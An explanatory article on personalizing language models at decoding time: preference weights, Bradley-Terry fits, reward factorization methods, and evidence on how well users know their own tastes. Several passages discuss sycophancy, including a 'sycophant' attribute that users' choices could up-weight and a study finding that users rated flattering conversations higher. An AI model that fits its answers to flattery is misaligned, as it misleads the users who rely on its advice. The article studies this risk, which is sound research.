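# Personalized alignment at decoding time: inferring a user's preference weights and steering a frozen language model with them

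## How one user's weights can steer a frozen language model

Personalized alignment at decoding time fits a language model's answers to one person without changing the model. A language model writes text piece by piece, and decoding is the step where it picks each piece. Developers usually align a model by training it further. They collect people's judgments of its answers and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until people approve of what it writes. Everybody then gets the same model. The decoding-time approach starts from such a model, freezes its parameters, and stores a short list of numbers for each user. These preference weights represent how much the user values qualities such as brevity or warmth, and they shift the scores of candidate words or responses as the model writes.

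### Tokens, rewards and choices

The frozen model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, it computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text it has written so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.95 and "a" 0.01. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the earlier tokens.

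A reward model is a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and scores the response's quality, say 2.1 for a clear explanation of a tax form and −0.4 for a rambling one. Developers seldom train it on such scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people find it far easier to recognize a good answer than to specify one. Developers therefore usually ask for pairwise comparisons. For example, a user sees two emails declining the same invitation and picks the shorter one.

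Getting from choices to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the log-odds of choosing response A over response B equal the difference in their rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two units higher has an 88% chance. These predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would not change them. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) fitted a richer model of this family to 115,396 votes on Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. In that model, an answer scoring 7 out of 10 for accuracy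 has a reward about one unit higher than an otherwise identical answer scoring 3, and a user with average tastes who does not reject both picks it 73% of the time.

For personalization, the reward has to belong to one user. The usual form is a weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, φ(x, y) the response's score on each reward dimension, and w_u the weights of user u. Suppose a user has a weight of 2 on conciseness and 0.5 on warmth. A terse reply that scores 0.8 on conciseness and 0.4 on warmth has a total reward of 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.8. A chattier reply that scores 0.3 and 1.0 has a total of 1.1. The difference is 0.7, so under the Bradley-Terry model this user picks the terse reply with a probability of about 67%. Subtracting the scores before applying the weights gives the same result, since the difference vector d is (0.5, −0.6) and w_u · d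 = 0.7.

A linear reward is restrictive because a positive weight on detail means that more detail is always better for this user, however long the answer already is. Some researchers instead represent a user as an ideal point and rank responses by their distance from it. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) contrasts this approach with its own linear reward. The weighted sum is still used because, once the dimensions exist, only a few numbers have to be learned for each new user.

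### The reweighted target

With r_u in hand, the tempting move is to hunt for the response with the highest reward. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give the standard warning that greedy maximization of this kind over-optimizes and can make the model worse. The usual remedy is to charge for distance. One looks for the distribution over responses that maximizes the expected reward minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the frozen model, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The solution has a closed form:

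p_target(y | x) = p_frozen(y | x) · exp(r_u(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the frozen model by a factor that grows exponentially with the user's reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the frozen model as the prior and the reward supplying the evidence.

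The factor 1/β is the guidance strength. Suppose the frozen model writes the chatty reply three times as often as the terse one. At β = 1 the reward gap of 0.7 multiplies the terse reply's relative odds by about 2, and the chatty reply still leads by 3 to 2. At β = 0.5 the factor is about 4, and the terse reply leads by 4 to 3. (Notation varies: Halpern and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here, so a larger β in their survey means a stronger pull.)

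Because the formula multiplies, it can promote only what the frozen model already writes occasionally, which may be a problem in practice. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in five countries choose among responses written to express different values. They compared these choices with what 21 language models wrote for the same prompts. The models' English answers matched only 41% of the people's preference scores. In 60 to 80% of cases, four samples from a model contained no answer that leaned toward tradition, or none that put economic and physical security first. A user who wants such an answer needs a very high guidance strength to get one.

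### Why the target needs an approximation

Nobody can compute this target directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. One can still sample from the target exactly, without computing the sum, by drawing complete responses from the frozen model and accepting each with a probability proportional to exp(r_u/β). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the running time of this method grows with the largest ratio between a response's target probability and its probability under the frozen model. That ratio can reach 2^H for a response of H tokens even when no single token's probability more than doubles.

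There is also an exact rule for picking one token at a time:

p_target(next token) ∝ p_frozen(next token) · E[exp(r_u / β)]

The expectation is over all the ways the frozen model might finish the response after that token. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, note that sampling would take time proportional to the response's length if these expectations were given exactly. But computing them is typically intractable too, since each requires a sum over the whole tree of continuations. Adjusting the next-token probabilities at each step and renormalizing generally gives a different result. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this is because different tokens lead to different futures, which a local adjustment ignores.

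Practical methods therefore replace the expectation with an estimate, often from a token-level reward model, which scores each possible next token. Small errors in the estimate can add up. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the alphabet has three letters, the target is a random string without the letter c, and the estimate is correct except that it is slightly too high whenever the latest letter is an a. If the excess is 10%, the sampler picks a about 52% of the time instead of 50%. Over 400 letters that adds roughly ten a's, about one standard deviation of their normal count, and the distortion measured in standard deviations grows with the square root of the length. The errors do not build up if the estimate is the exact expectation for some slightly different reward.

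A sampler can correct for the errors, but doing so is slow. Golowich and colleagues prove that if it has only approximate values and no other knowledge of the target's structure, the number of queries it needs grows roughly with the square of the sequence length. Plain token-by-token reweighting avoids these extra queries but doesn't correct the errors.

### One reward for everyone, or one model each

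Standard alignment fits a single reward to everyone's pooled comparisons. Suppose half the users favor a table by two units of reward and half dislike it by two units. Their probabilities of choosing the version with the table are 88% and 12%. The pooled share is 50%, so the fitted difference in reward is zero, even though none of the users is indifferent to the table. More generally, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry users.

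Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the pooled fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating another candidate. The rule rewards broad acceptability, and Halpern and colleagues relay the classic complaint that it favors bland options over ones that some people love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues show how it can also do harm, using a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, and the students who depend on the grant lose the most.

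The Arena votes suggest that disagreement is common even over formatting. For a user with average tastes, a response with a table beats an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, yet Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer the version without the table and that 46% dislike emoji. They then simulated users with these tastes and had a program choose among ten models' answers to each prompt. Its predicted win rate against always using the single best model was 54% when it was given only the prompt and the answers, and 65% when it was also given the user's tastes. No real person judged these selections. The estimates also treat every vote as independent, so some of the apparent disagreement between people may be individuals' preferences changing from day to day. Even allowing for that, it is hard to serve such a large minority by following average tastes.

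The opposite extreme is to train a model for every user, but each user provides little data. A reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons, according to Shenfeld and colleagues. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of only 19.5 examples per user in PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences. Both papers also call separate models too expensive to train and maintain. However, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points to adapters such as LoRA, small sets of extra parameters that make training and storage per user much cheaper than full retraining. An adapter must still be trained on the small amount of data each user provides.

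### Methods that take the weights as given

Research on balancing several rewards had already found a way to avoid training a model for each preference. The older practice was to train a model on one weighted combination of the rewards and start again for each new weighting. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead trains one network per reward, all from the same starting point, and then averages the networks' parameters in proportions set by the user's preferences. The averaging works because networks that start from the same pretrained model stay close enough to blend; it would not obviously work otherwise.

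MOD, a method by Shi and colleagues, keeps the specialized networks separate and adds their logits for each next token in proportion to the user's weights. With three objectives weighted equally, MOD achieved 12.8% more overall reward than parameter averaging. Both methods require training one network per objective, regardless of the number of users.

Neither method infers a user's weights. MOD works "for any given weighting", and its experiments test weightings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Rewarded soups can search for the best proportions, but only if the user's reward is already available to test them against. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) decodes for whichever weights give the worst result, which is a sensible precaution when the user is unknown but doesn't help infer that user's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues note that earlier methods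 assume that the reward functions already exist and that users state their preferences explicitly.

### From a formula to a working system

Filling that gap takes a series of steps, and most of them happen before the frozen model writes a word:

1. Choose the reward dimensions. If a user cares about something that no dimension measures, no weights will describe that user.
2. Gather evidence of what the user wants, from comparisons, past conversations or a description in words.
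3. Estimate the weights from the evidence.
4. Check how firm the estimate is, since a few choices may fit very different weights equally well.
5. Guide the frozen model with the weights, at some guidance strength.
6. Test whether the user actually prefers the result.
7. Keep the weights valid as the user's tastes and tasks change.

A mistake early in the list can go unnoticed for a long time. Text steered by the wrong weights will still score well on a reward computed with those weights, so only a test against the user's own judgment will reveal the error.

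Systems also differ in where the user's preferences enter. Drift, the method of Kim and colleagues, scores each attribute of the text the same way for every user, then multiplies the scores by the individual user's weights. In *PAD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead feed a statement of the preference into the reward model, which infers the weights. Keeping the weights separate from the reward signals makes them easy to inspect and adjust. They can be determined directly from the user's comparisons, and a user who finds the tone too warm can lower one number. Stating the preference spares the user from making comparisons, but the result then depends on how well people can describe what they want and on how the reward model interprets it.

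## Choosing the dimensions that receive weights

Developers must choose the reward dimensions before they meet most of their users, but people differ in which qualities they notice and how much they value them. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) found both differences when people compared interface designs. Some participants judged by color, others by layout or font. Those who considered the images disagreed about whether they were a helpful visual aid or a distraction. Participants' reasons also changed with the task, and they mentioned readable fonts more often for a reading app. People probably differ in the same ways when they judge written answers. The list of dimensions must cover what people care about but be short enough that a few choices from a user are enough to estimate the weights.

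### A fixed list with trained scorers

The most direct approach is to list the dimensions, pay people to rate responses on each one, and train a model to predict their ratings. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) did this for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on each quality, with at least three people rating each response. The resulting reward model outputs five scores instead of one. Because verbosity has its own score, the model has to distinguish length from quality. A model trained only on pairwise comparisons may learn that length itself is good, since longer answers win more often.

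On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. The team and its contractor had already discarded about half of all annotations, including those of people who consistently disagreed with the rest. This filtering makes sense for a quality like verbosity, since two people can agree that an answer is long and still disagree about whether they like it. But helpfulness is itself a value judgment, so a single helpfulness score averages over the tastes that personalization is supposed to recover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement they filtered out may have been individual preference.

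Adding a sixth quality to HelpSteer2's five would require another round of human ratings. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) avoids this by having a language model score responses, given a definition of the quality and a few scored examples. It still uses HelpSteer2's five qualities, but the same method could score others with little extra work.

### Attributes scored by prompting

Drift takes the cheap route furthest. Kim and colleagues call their technique differential prompting. They take a small language model and compute how probable a given response is under two different system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the user's question. The neutral prompt s₀ is "You are an AI assistant." The other, sᵢ, adds a cue, as in "You are an emotional AI assistant." The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

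φᵢ(x, y) = log p(y | x, sᵢ) − log p(y | x, s₀)

Suppose a reply to someone who has lost a job has a log-probability of −42 under the emotional prompt and −45 under the neutral one. Its score is the difference, 3, so the small model is about 20 times as likely to write this reply when told to be emotional. A flat, factual reply would score near zero or below. This method needs no human ratings or trained scorer, and adding an attribute requires writing only one sentence. Because the score is a sum over tokens, it can also be used later to steer the text token by token.

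Kim and colleagues wrote 41 candidate attributes this way, ranging from "concise" and "formal" to "old-fashioned," "utilitarian" and "eco-friendly." Using all 41 is practical when estimating a user's weights, but during decoding each attribute requires another run of the small model for every token. Drift therefore keeps only the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative.

Kim and colleagues tested how shortening the list of attributes affects predictions of users' choices, using weights estimated from 40 comparisons per user. Cutting the list from 40 attributes to 10 made the predictions only modestly worse. Even five attributes predicted choices much better than HelpSteer2's five. The predictions worsened slightly more for real people from PRISM than for simulated users, which the researchers take as a sign that real preferences are more complex. Only six real users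 had enough data, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

Drift and HelpSteer2 both use five dimensions, but the comparison is uneven because Drift picks its five from the long pool separately for each user, while HelpSteer2's are the same for everybody. Nearly everyone also wants more of three of HelpSteer2's dimensions (helpfulness, correctness and coherence), so even a scorer that measures them very precisely can be of little use for telling readers apart.

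The weak point of differential prompting is that nobody has checked whether each prompt measures what its name suggests. Kim and colleagues concede that the method may miss some attributes, but argue that unreliable ones are unlikely to survive selection. An attribute that is mostly noise won't predict a user's choices, so it won't get a large weight. That reasoning doesn't cover an attribute that predicts well but is misnamed. If the "engineer" prompt mainly makes numbered lists more probable, a user who likes numbered lists will get a high weight on engineering. The predictions will be fine, but the label will mislead anyone who tries to adjust the weight.

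### Dimensions learned from many users

Reward factorization learns the dimensions from people's choices instead of taking them from a list. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, starts from a table with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. Each filled cell records which response the user chose. If every user's reward is a weighted sum of the same J dimensions, the log-odds of the choice in each cell equal w_u · d. The table of log-odds is then the product of two much smaller tables, one with J weights for each user and the other with J score differences for each pair.

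Learning both tables at once is unstable, because a change in one can offset a change in the other and the fit can get stuck in a poor solution. PReF therefore starts with a singular value decomposition, which finds the small tables whose product comes closest to the recorded choices. It then trains a neural network to compute the dimensions from the text, and adjusts the network and the weights together to maximize the probability of the observed choices. An L2 penalty, which grows with the sum of the squared weights, keeps the weights from growing without limit. Leaving out either the decomposition or the penalty made the results vary more between training runs.

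On PRISM, with 40 comparisons from each new user, using more than six dimensions brought little improvement. The singular values of the training data level off at about the same point, so a developer could use them to estimate a suitable number in advance. However, PReF needs many users to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants hardly ever did, so Shenfeld and colleagues added simulated users until each prompt had 50 judgments. The six dimensions may therefore partly describe how language models play human roles rather than how people's preferences differ.

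Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learned dimensions from real people's choices in PRISM. They took the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent a response and learned a linear map from these to a few scores, along with weights for every training user. For a new user, they kept the map and fitted only the weights. They tested this on 643 people whose choices had not been used to learn the map, with an average of just under four comparisons per person. LoRe predicted 71% of these people's other choices, against 61% for a single reward model shared by everyone. The advantage was smaller for paid workers comparing summaries of Reddit posts, at 66.7% against 64.3% with the larger of two training sets. It reached about seven points for one set of simulated users, but each of those users was built as a weighted sum of ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe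 assumes.

### Why a learned weight has no fixed meaning

Choices alone can't determine what the learned dimensions are. Take any invertible matrix R, meaning any way of mixing the dimensions that can be undone. Then

w · φ = ((R⁻¹)ᵀ w) · (R φ)

Together, the transformed weights and dimensions give every response the same reward as the originals, so they predict the same choices and steer the frozen model in the same way. No amount of data can distinguish the two versions.

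A weight describes the effect of one dimension while the others stay constant, so it depends on what the others are. The user in the earlier example has a weight of 2 on conciseness and 0.5 on warmth, and the terse reply, which scored 0.8 and 0.4, had a total reward of 1.8. If we keep warmth but replace conciseness with the sum of conciseness and warmth, the terse reply scores 1.2 and 0.4, and weights of 2 and −1.5 give it the same total. The chattier reply's total also stays at 1.1. The weight on warmth has gone from positive to negative, even though the user's taste and the way warmth is measured haven't changed.

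PReF's L2 penalty rules out some of these alternatives. It would favor the original weights here, because their squares add up to 4.25 instead of 6.25. But rotating the dimensions leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so infinitely many versions remain. LoRe requires each user's weights to be nonnegative and add up to one (a simplex). That excludes more of the alternatives, though several can still fit if no user's weights lie near a corner of the simplex.

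This matters only when someone wants to read the weights, compare them across two training runs, or lock one of them. Shenfeld and colleagues named the dimensions afterwards by showing GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each one. On data from simulated users whose traits they had chosen, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness," which are close to those traits. That is encouraging, but a label based on extreme examples may not describe how the dimension affects an ordinary answer.

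### Naming the dimensions first

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) name each dimension before fitting a weight to it. They give a language model pairs of options and ask it for reasons to choose each one. The model then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions and describes the low and high end of each. Next, it compares pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns these comparisons into scores. Finally, a text-embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and a regression finds the direction in this embedding space that best predicts the scores. Users supply none of the reasons, so the list can miss motives that people have but the language model doesn't produce.

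Using named dimensions did not seem to reduce accuracy. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each person made 20 choices. Weights on the named dimensions predicted held-out choices more accurately than weights on the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They were also at least as accurate as weights on principal components, the unnamed directions that capture the most variation in the embeddings.

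Wojtowicz and colleagues also built a list for chatbot answers, including conciseness, structure, actionability and emotional resonance, but they didn't test it on people. Its 15 dimensions capture only 6% of the variation among the answers' embeddings, compared with 15% for the dilemmas. The low figure may matter less than it seems to, because they computed it from answers drawn at random, which presumably differ mostly in topic, while a user chooses between answers to the same question.

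### Units and overlap

Even when a dimension has a name, the meaning of its weight depends on the units of its score. If a developer multiplies every conciseness score by ten, a weight one tenth as large gives the same reward. Two weights are therefore comparable only if their scores have a similar spread. In HelpSteer2, the standard deviation is 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.65 for coherence, so with a weight of 1 on each, a typical difference in helpfulness changes the reward about twice as much as a typical difference in coherence. The usual remedy is to standardize each score by dividing it by its standard deviation over a common set of responses. Subtracting the mean as well does not affect comparisons between responses.

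The units of each dimension also affect the estimated weights. An L2 penalty shrinks the weights of dimensions with a small spread the most, because those dimensions need large weights to have any effect. Drift sets each weight in proportion to the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, which inflates the influence of dimensions with a large spread. If one attribute's scores are twice as spread out for no good reason, its weight also doubles, so its influence relative to the other attributes is four times what it should be. Drift's published algorithm has no rescaling step, so a prompt that changes the wording drastically, such as the one for internet slang, may have an unearned advantage in the selection.

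The responses used for standardizing also need to be chosen carefully. Better models raised average coherence from 3.30 out of 4 in the first HelpSteer dataset to 3.64 in the second, and the spread of scores shrank. When nearly every answer is coherent, users' choices reveal almost nothing about how much they value coherence.

Correlated dimensions are harder to deal with. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. Suppose a developer standardizes both and estimates that a user has a weight of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on correctness. The resulting reward has a correlation of 0.95 with helpfulness alone, so this user's choices would look nearly the same as those of someone who only cares about helpfulness. But the negative weight seems to show that the user prefers errors, and it would start to matter if decoding produced answers that scored high on one quality and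 low on the other. The developer can separate the two weights only with comparisons such as a helpful answer with a mistake against a correct but useless one, and such pairs are rare.

Long lists make this worse. Drift's pool contains both "emotional" and "empathetic," and both "respectful" and "modest and polite." Drift also subtracts the same neutral log-probability when computing every score, so a response that is unusual under the neutral prompt tends to score higher on every dimension. The chatbot dimensions of Wojtowicz and colleagues also overlap. On average, the other 14 predict 46% of the variance of any one of them, compared with 12% for the moral dilemmas. A developer can merge near-duplicates or switch to principal components, which are uncorrelated but no longer correspond to the named dimensions.

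### Which dimensions a user may change

The dimensions so far have been matters of taste, but including harmlessness makes the range of allowed weights a safety decision. Suppose two answers differ only in harmlessness, with scores of 0.9 and 0.2. At β = 1, a weight of 1 doubles the relative odds of the safer answer, a weight of zero leaves the frozen model's odds unchanged, and a weight of −1 doubles the odds of the harmful answer. LoRe and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) restrict weights to a simplex, which rules out negative values. Drift and PReF allow negative weights, which are useful for expressing dislikes. For example, one PRISM user who practiced languages with chatbots tended to reject answers full of proverbs and old-fashioned English. On a simplex, a user can express a dislike only if the list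 of dimensions also contains the opposite quality.

Restricting the weights to a simplex provides only limited protection for safety. The weights must add up to one, so raising one lowers at least one other. If a user always picks the shorter of two equally harmless answers, the best-fitting weights put everything on conciseness and nothing on harmlessness, even though the choices had nothing to do with safety. If the dimensions are learned, they may not include harmlessness, and higher scores may not mean safer answers.

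Some dimensions are questionable whether their weight is positive or negative. Drift's candidates include "sycophant" and "conspiracy," and a user who keeps choosing flattering answers would get a positive weight on sycophancy. Kim and colleagues note that developers can see such a weight and block the attribute before decoding. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized models affect people over time, warns that sycophancy and personalization could compound each other, since a model that has information about someone's worldview can fit its advice to it. The study didn't measure this effect but suggested it for future research.

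*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three levels of control. Laws rule out some content for everyone, such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Within the law, each provider sets its own limits, so companies may differ on whether to allow jokes from the political extremes. Users can change the rest, such as reading level and style. No lower level can override a higher one. An earlier version, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), also allows for requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints on a contentious topic regardless of the user's settings. It leaves open which principles should decide what belongs at each level.

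Later proposals agree that personalization should have limits. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) treats tone, length, formatting and terminology as low-stakes preferences that a system can often follow safely, and would let personalization modify the objective only within constraints. Gârbacea proposes that systems refuse to adapt to preferences for misinformation or harmful content, with these limits set through public deliberation and procedures that people can contest.

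The argument for letting users set more of the weights is that the weights will otherwise reflect somebody else's values. Kirk and colleagues point out that alignment has typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people working to a few developers' guidelines. That is a strong objection to fixing a model's politics or manners for everybody, but a weak one to fixing correctness, since hardly anyone asks for wrong answers. HelpSteer2's dimensions may be most useful here, because those that distinguish users least are good candidates for a constant weight.

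Even when harmlessness has a constant weight, a user's other preferences can always outweigh it in the sum. With a weight of 2, the safer answer in the example above gains 1.4 units of reward, so the harmful answer still scores higher if the user's other preferences favor it by 2 units. The legal limits in Kirk and colleagues' scheme therefore need a separate mechanism. Kim and colleagues recommend running a safety classifier on the finished response and rejecting the response if it fails.

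It is harder to decide whether users should control flattery than whether they should control style or help with crimes. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of people who customize social chatbots, found that some wanted warmth and empathy while others wanted challenge and accountability. It suggests letting users set how much affirmation and criticism they receive, and telling them clearly which behaviors they can't change. Developers could reasonably let users adjust warmth but keep correctness fixed, so that a warm answer still points out the mistake in someone's business plan. But if the warmth scorer also rewards agreement, a user who asks for a kinder tone will get a more compliant assistant too. Developers should therefore check how much scores on the fixed dimensions change when a user changes an adjustable one.

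## Obtaining evidence of what the user wants

A developer who has chosen the dimensions still has no weights for a new user. The user can set them directly with sliders, write a few sentences about what they like, or choose between pairs of responses. The developer can also record ordinary use, such as which answers the user copies or how they edit a draft.

| Source | Effort for the user | Information | Typical error |
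|---|---|---|---|
| Weights set directly | Seconds per dimension | A number for every dimension | User and scorer mean different things by the same word |
| Written self-description | A few minutes, once | Anything the user can put into words, even if no dimension measures it | Vague wording that a language model must interpret |
| Stored pairwise comparisons | Reading two responses per choice | At most one bit per choice, but about actual responses | A few choices fit many different weights |
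| Edits, clicks and other traces | None | Plentiful | The action had some other cause |

Sliders show the ratio between a user's weights but not their overall scale, although they seem to give the most information for the least effort. Suppose a user sets conciseness to 80 and warmth to 40, a ratio of 2 to 1. Weights of 2 and 1 fit these settings, and so do weights of 20 and 10. Now take a reply that scores 0.5 higher on conciseness and 0.5 lower on warmth than another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the user would prefer it to the other reply 62% of the time with the smaller weights and 99% of the time with the larger ones. Multiplying every weight by ten changes the output exactly as multiplying the guidance strength by ten would, so someone has to set that strength separately.

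Traces require no extra effort from the user but are hard to interpret. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants and had each of them talk with four anonymous models side by side. The researchers recorded which model each person wrote to first and how much they wrote to each one. The favorite implied by these traces matched the person's explicit judgments only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. People's ratings agreed with the prices they said they would pay 72% of the time. Someone may write more to a model because they like it or because its answer confused them. Edits are probably better evidence, since the original and the edited version form a pairwise comparison, but correcting a date in a draft doesn't show which tone the user prefers.

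### Whether people know their own weights

The usual argument for relying on choices is that people cannot state their own weights. It goes back to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their judgments. In their view, people explain a judgment with a plausible theory of what should have mattered, so the explanation is correct only when that theory is correct. For example, someone who picks an answer for its length may believe they picked it for its accuracy.

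Decision researchers ask people to judge many cases that vary in several attributes, fit the weights that best reproduce the judgments, and compare these with the weights people report. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites such work by Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), Reilly and Doherty (1992), and Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), which found only a partial match. The paper adds that a poor match need not mean poor self-knowledge, because people may judge inconsistently or the researcher may have measured something other than what people had in mind.

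*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge. In each of three studies, about 240 people made 100 choices each between homes to rent or films to watch, which varied on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. For the average person, the correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded.

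The participants did more than infer their weights from their own behavior. Strangers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, still described that person's weights less accurately than the person did. Morris and colleagues argue that older studies underestimated people by assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. In their data, only 40% did so, and the others took shortcuts such as basing the decision on a single attribute. Personalization methods also assume a weighted sum, so they may misjudge users who take such shortcuts.

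Other evidence is mixed. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which tests whether language models can report their own weights, describes the findings on whether people can do so as divided. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021) asked people to choose how to allocate a service fairly and then say what had influenced their choices. Their answers were generally right but consistently overstated the role of health problems, perhaps because health is a respectable reason to give.

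So the claim that people cannot state their weights is too strong. However, the choices in Morris and colleagues' studies made self-report unusually easy. Participants saw a value for each attribute, whereas chatbot users aren't shown a value for an answer's warmth. The participants had also just made 100 choices and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose.

### Abstract priorities and concrete requests

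Chen and colleagues' own study tests how well people know what they value in chatbot answers. Before using any model, 1,396 PRISM participants rated the importance of seven qualities from 0 to 100. They then scored 29,347 responses. The importance ratings bunched near the top, with averages of 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for fluency, and 33 people gave all seven qualities the same number.

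The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each response and chose seven to represent the seven qualities. Among answers to the same prompt, an extra standard deviation of length raised the score by 5.6 points, though the survey hadn't asked about length. People who gave a quality higher priority put barely any more weight on the matching feature, with an average effect of 0.09 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

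Much of that may reflect poor measurement rather than poor self-knowledge. The feature used for factuality, for example, counted numbers and capitalized words. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote each response, the average effect rose to 0.93 points, and it was near zero when they paired each priority with the wrong quality. People who said they cared about creativity tended to favor models that others found creative. A developer who offers a slider therefore needs a scorer that measures what users understand the slider's label to mean.

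Concrete requests were more useful for predicting how people responded to length. Some participants had asked in written feedback for shorter answers, others for longer ones. In the fitted model, someone who asked for brevity in every other conversation has a weight on length about 6 points lower than someone who never asked, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. The difference was roughly half as large when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Their automatic rules caught only about a fifth of such requests, so the estimates are rough.

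Neither written requests nor importance ratings helped much in predicting which response a person would score higher. A shared model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the written requests raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while adding either the importance ratings or weights fitted to the person's other conversations gained nothing. Improving the shared model gained 1.1 points. These results are hard to reconcile with LoRe's ten-point advantage on the same dataset. The two studies used different features, and Chen and colleagues' shared model also accounted for which language model had written each response, which may have left less for personal information to add. Their participants also had a median of only six conversations each.

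A preference weight inferred accurately from a user's choices may still not reflect what the user wants. In PRISM-X, a language model scored conversations for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Each extra point was associated with users' ratings about 2.3 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for length and other traits. But few people would ask for flattery, which is a good reason to let an explicit instruction override an inferred weight.

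### Descriptions against choices

Two studies directly compare a written description with choices. PRISM participants had written a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave, and Shenfeld and colleagues used these as system prompts. The resulting answers had a win rate of 61.9% against unpersonalized answers. PReF, which ignores the description and fits weights to the user's choices, had a win rate of 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten.

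However, simulated users made most of the choices, and a language model judged the answers. Prompting did less well with real people in PRISM-X. Some participants got a model whose prompt contained their demographic details, and others got one whose prompt also summarized their written preferences and past choices. On the opening turn, participants picked the prompted model 17.7% of the time and the same kind of model without a personal prompt 22% of the time.

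Much of this penalty seems to come from length. The prompted models' first answers averaged 262 characters instead of 306, and an extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted models' disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. This is still a problem for developers, because a prompt that describes the user can unintentionally change the length of answers.

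The other comparison is with the language-to-weights approach, in which a language model reads the user's written description and assigns a weight to each reward. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, tested this against Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), which starts with equal weights and updates them with the user's choices. Both methods then used their weights to blend specialized networks, as rewarded soups does. The table gives BPM's share of wins against language-to-weights, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

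| Task | After 100 choices | After 500 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing radiology reports | 59.6% | 81.9% |
| Captioning images | 72.0% | 76.2% |
| Writing stories | 58.9% | 72.4% |

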